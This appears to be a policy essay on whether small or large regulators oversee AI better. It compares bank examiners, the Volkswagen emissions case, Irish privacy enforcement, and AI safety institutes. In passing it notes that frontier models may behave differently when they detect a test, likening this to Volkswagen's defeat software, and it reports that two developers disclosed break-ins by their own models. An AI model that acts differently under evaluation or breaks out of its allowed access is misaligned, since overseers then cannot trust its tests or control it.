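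| Body | Releases covered | Faults found | Acted on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and strong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Large and weak | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6% |
| Large, with power to act | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Small, without power to act | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6% |

These inputs are invented, and they make the result depend entirely on power. The small body examines fewer releases but tests them better, so both bodies find 30 per cent of all faults (0.6 × 0.5 and 1.0 × 0.3). With other numbers, size or skill would matter too. If the number of releases doubled and the small body could examine only 30 per cent of them, its effect would drop to 12 per cent.

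In the model, one very low factor limits the overall effect, so more testers can't make up for a lack of power. Even if the large, weak body found every fault in every release, developers would ignore four out of five findings, and its effect would be 20 per cent, still less than the small body's 24 per cent.

Multiplying the three shares assumes that faults are spread evenly across releases and that developers are as likely to fix a serious fault as a trivial one. Both assumptions are probably wrong. A small body can choose which releases to examine, and if the riskiest 60 per cent contain 90 per cent of the faults, its effect rises to 36 per cent. But serious faults may cost more to fix, so developers may be less willing to fix them. If faults are spread evenly and developers act on only 20 per cent of the serious findings, the small body's effect on serious faults is 6 per cent.

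The model also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a competent inspection may fix faults before submitting an AI model. This probably helps regulators with real powers more than those without them.

Independence has no column of its own because it can affect all three factors. Politicians or companies can influence which releases a regulator examines, what it reports and whether it acts.

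### Two examiners for the same bank

American banking offers an unusually clean comparison between regulators. Many state-licensed banks answer to both a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining the same bank every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Because the turns follow the calendar, neither regulator should systematically examine the bank when it is in worse condition.

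*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave banks between 1996 and 2010. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to 3 or worse, although both groups applied the same rules. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades.

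After a federal examination, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits and held more capital. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the tougher supervision doesn't seem to have reduced credit, at least in the short run.

Tougher supervision isn't necessarily better, but other results suggest that the state examiners were too soft. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. Banks with a larger gap in their past ratings were also more likely to get into severe trouble later, and an increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns don't prove that leniency caused the failures. The abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" regulation, whereas the 2013 draft said that it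 does.

The federal agencies were stricter than the state banking departments and are much larger than any of them, but the differences among states suggest that headcount wasn't the reason. Agarwal and colleagues found no systematic link between a state's leniency and its number of examiners per bank or its budget per dollar of bank assets. States that spent more of their budget on training were less lenient, as were states with more experienced examiners.

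Local economic conditions mattered most. When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal examiners grew by about half. State regulators probably wanted to protect local jobs and lending, which federal agencies had less reason to worry about. A government whose economy depends on a few AI developers may face the same pressure. Mint's column makes a related point in favour of UK AISI, that its London base gives it some distance from Silicon Valley's money and ideas.

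Staff numbers may still matter. States may hire more examiners when their banks are in trouble, which would hide any benefit from the extra staff. The Texan thrifts that lost most of their supervisors took more risks. The banks in the sample were also small, typically with around $100 million in assets in 1996, and their examiners had a standard method to follow. In AI, where the tests are still new, differences in skill could matter more.

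The study's measure of skill, the number of a state's examiners who later found jobs in finance, is also open to question. States with more such moves were less lenient, which is also the study's main evidence against the revolving door as a cause of leniency. This result fits the findings on SEC lawyers better than those on patent examiners.

### How a five-person team caught Volkswagen

The best-known case of a small group outdoing large regulators began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, studied whether diesel cars could be clean on the road. It wasn't looking for cheating. American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were stricter than European ones. If diesel cars sold in the United States met those limits in ordinary driving, European governments could demand the same.

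ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago* (Morgan, 2015) describes five engineers and a $50,000 study. The team's own slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), put the award at $69,387, which is probably more reliable. Either figure is less than a year's salary for one senior tester at UK AISI.

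In spring 2013 the team drove three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, around California with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. It had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but had difficulty finding cars. In California it could also use the state regulator's laboratory, where both Volkswagens emitted half the legal limit or less. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

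Software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory test and turned on the full emission controls only during it. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that the authorities missed this because, after certification, American carmakers ran most of the follow-up tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. European governments did more of their own testing before cars went on sale, but they also missed the software. Several thousand more laboratory tests might have missed it too, because the cars would have passed them all.

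The small team succeeded because it used a different kind of test, which a large agency could also have used. The team was somewhat lucky too, since many cheap studies find nothing and we don't hear about them. The EPA had caught companies using defeat devices several times since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973.

The team also couldn't force Volkswagen to act. It submitted its report in May 2014, and ICCT told the EPA and California's regulator about the results. Volkswagen disputed the findings, then issued a recall that didn't fix the problem, according to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*. Both agencies kept testing. In its notice of violation, the EPA wrote that Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after the agencies made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The admission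 came in September 2015, 16 months after the report.

In the three-factor model, the university team covered almost none of the market and found a very large fault, but could not act on it. The agencies covered the whole market and could act, but they had been using a test that the cars could detect. Regulators face the same problem with frontier models that behave differently when they detect a test. The case supports funding several small, independent teams that choose their own methods, alongside a regulator that can follow up their findings.

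The scandal also changed official testing. ICCT reports that governments in the EU, the United States, China, India and South Korea now measure emissions in real driving, and that EU members must run a minimum number of independent tests every year.

### Did more money make the Irish regulator faster?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a useful test of whether funding speeds up enforcement. Under the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads any investigation of it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, LinkedIn and TikTok all have that office in Ireland. The commission's budget grew from about €12 million in 2018 to about €28 million in 2024, and its staff roughly doubled.

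The table gives the dates of eight of its best-known cases, taken from the commission's own announcements.

| Case | Opened | Decided | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, advertising | August 2018 | October 2024 | 74 | €310 million |
| WhatsApp, transparency | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million |
| Twitter, late breach report | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 | €450,000 |
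| Meta, unprotected passwords | April 2019 | September 2024 | 65 | €91 million |
| Instagram, children's data | September 2020 | September 2022 | 24 | €405 million |
| Facebook, data scraping | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 | €265 million |
| TikTok, children's data | September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 | €345 million |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 | €530 million |

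As its budget grew, the commission appears to have become faster if cases are grouped by when it opened them, but slower if they are grouped by when it decided them. The four cases that it opened in 2018 and 2019 took 49 months on average, and the four from 2020 and 2021 took 28. The four that it decided by the end of 2022 took 25 months on average, and the four that it decided later took 52.

Both comparisons are distorted because they leave out unfinished cases. A regulator's early decisions can come only from its quickest cases, and the table omits any case from 2020 or 2021 that is still open. The commission also gained experience over these years, so even a real improvement might not be due to the funding. The record is consistent with funding having helped, but it is weak evidence that it did.

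Despite its funding, the commission was slow by the standards of AI. The fastest of these cases took 19 months, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Large fines also lead to long appeals, and the commission can't collect a fine until a court confirms it.

The other European authorities repeatedly thought Ireland was too lenient. In the WhatsApp case, the commission proposed a fine of at most €50 million. Its counterparts objected, their joint board required it to reconsider the amount, and the fine rose to €225 million. Ireland gets a lot of tax and many jobs from these companies, so the commission's position resembles that of the American state bank examiners. Nobody has shown that the tax and jobs influenced its decisions, and cautious lawyers could have proposed the same amounts.

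Luxembourg's small data protection authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021, then the largest fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A small regulator can evidently act against a very large company, at least one case at a time.

### UK AISI and CAISI

The closest comparison in AI is between UK AISI and CAISI, but it doesn't test the question directly, because neither body has any power over developers and UK AISI is both larger and better resourced. Judging by developers' model cards, UK AISI is known to have found more faults. It also has up to twice as much money per person, according to Transformer's figures.

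But CAISI and UK AISI differ in many ways besides money. CAISI has lost two directors and can no longer publish freely, and it seems to have less influence within its government than UK AISI. CAISI's other tasks also leave fewer people to test American models. But it is part of the developers' home government, so companies may tell it things they don't mention in public.

Comparing two bodies that differ in so many ways can't isolate the effect of money. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million a year CAISI could do something similar to its present work, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". He was commenting on the modest increase in H.R. 9363. A budget as large as UK AISI's could improve CAISI's testing much more, but no one in government would be obliged to listen to the agency.

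It is more informative to compare CAISI before and after June 2026, when the administration stopped CAISI's reports. Its budget stayed the same, and Transformer's sources say that it continued to test models. But losing the freedom to publish made the same experts much less useful to everyone outside government, because the public no longer learned anything from their work.

### Where small bodies fail

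A small body can keep up only if there are few enough releases to examine. If it can examine 12 a year and there are 20, it covers 60 per cent of them. If cheaper computing lets many more companies train dangerous models and there are 100 releases, it covers 12 per cent. Picking the riskiest models helps, but the regulator must then guess a model's risks before testing it.

A small body is also weak when incidents overlap. Suppose three serious incidents occur each year at random times, and one team needs eight weeks to investigate each. The chance that another incident begins before the team finishes the current one is 37 per cent. With two teams, the chance that two more begin in that time is only 8 per cent. Real incidents may cluster more than this, because developers release similar models at about the same time and one disclosure leads other developers to search their logs. In July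 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed separate break-ins by their models within about ten days of each other.

Litigation can occupy a small legal team for years. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the EU's highest court did not confirm that the fine was void until 2024. By then the Commission had imposed a smaller fine of about €376 million for part of the same conduct, which Intel was also challenging in court. In the earlier caseload calculation, a formal case takes 80 person-weeks a year. A regulator with four lawyers could handle two such cases and nothing else, and a developer's lawyers would know it. The regulator might then avoid justified cases because it had too few lawyers to defend them.

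Small bodies also depend on a few people. If only two staff members can judge tests for biological weapons, and each has a one-in-three chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one leaves and an 11 per cent chance that both do. Losing both would stop that testing until the regulator could hire and train replacements. With six such experts, the chance that all leave in the same year is about one in 730.

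Because of these weaknesses, a regulator probably needs to be above some minimum size, though nobody has established what it is. A body that has to defend its orders in court and investigate several incidents at once needs more people than one that only tests models for willing developers. Outside experts and borrowed lawyers can handle some of the extra work at busy times, but they don't know the regulator's cases or the companies as well as its own staff do.

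### Pooling between countries

Countries that can't each afford enough experts could share them. Sharing suits AI better than many other products because a developer often sells the same model everywhere. In the caseload calculation, 20 releases a year required 32 testers and scientists. If 22 countries each did this work alone, they would need 704 people, most of whom would repeat the same tests. Two independent teams of 32 would need only 64 people, or about three from each country, and could still check each other's results.

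The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, already links national testing bodies. Its members have run joint tests, and the early rounds showed that small differences in method could change the results. The network is therefore useful for agreeing on methods, but it has no power over developers. Most national bodies also lack this power. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies in their sample can act on what they find.

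Finland, Norway and 20 other countries back a newer project, an international monitoring body for AI, according to Issue 112 of the EU AI Act Newsletter. Support from 22 governments could bring money and staff, but the body would still need access to the models. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and their governments could discourage them from cooperating. According to a Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues, global coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, and it will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

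If the joint testers found a dangerous fault, each country would still have to act under its own law, because the countries would be sharing results but not power. How much the others gain from one country's action depends on what the developer changes, and Schwab and colleagues describe two views of this. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers better paperwork, so other countries gain little from EU rules. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If that is right, a fix ordered by the AI Office would also protect users in Kenya and Canada.

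Pooling can weaken supervision, as the American bank examiners show. Before the alternating system began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw the same banks every year. Afterwards, each agency relied on the other's examination in alternate years. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed, and found that the banks in the new system got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. The change saved money but weakened the stricter supervisor. If countries agree to accept one another's tests of AI models, developers will have a reason to go to the most lenient tester.

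Joint examinations avoid some of this. A team with members from several countries would find it harder to go easy on one country's favourite company, and the Irish fines suggest that foreign colleagues will object if the lead authority seems too soft. But joint decisions take longer. In the WhatsApp case, the authorities argued for about eight months between the Irish draft and the final decision. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by letting one country order urgent measures at once and having the others review them later.

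Secrets are also harder to keep in a group. If each of 22 governments has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking an unfixed vulnerability, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year is about 20 per cent. The joint body could limit this by giving full details only to the countries that need them in order to act, and a summary to the rest, but members that pay for the tests may resent getting less.

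The strongest reason for smaller countries to pool resources may be bargaining power. Schwab and colleagues note that each of them "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". A developer could lose little by ignoring one such country's request for access. It would have more to lose if 22 countries made access for a joint testing team a condition of selling to their governments. They could do that through their own purchasing rules without waiting for a treaty.
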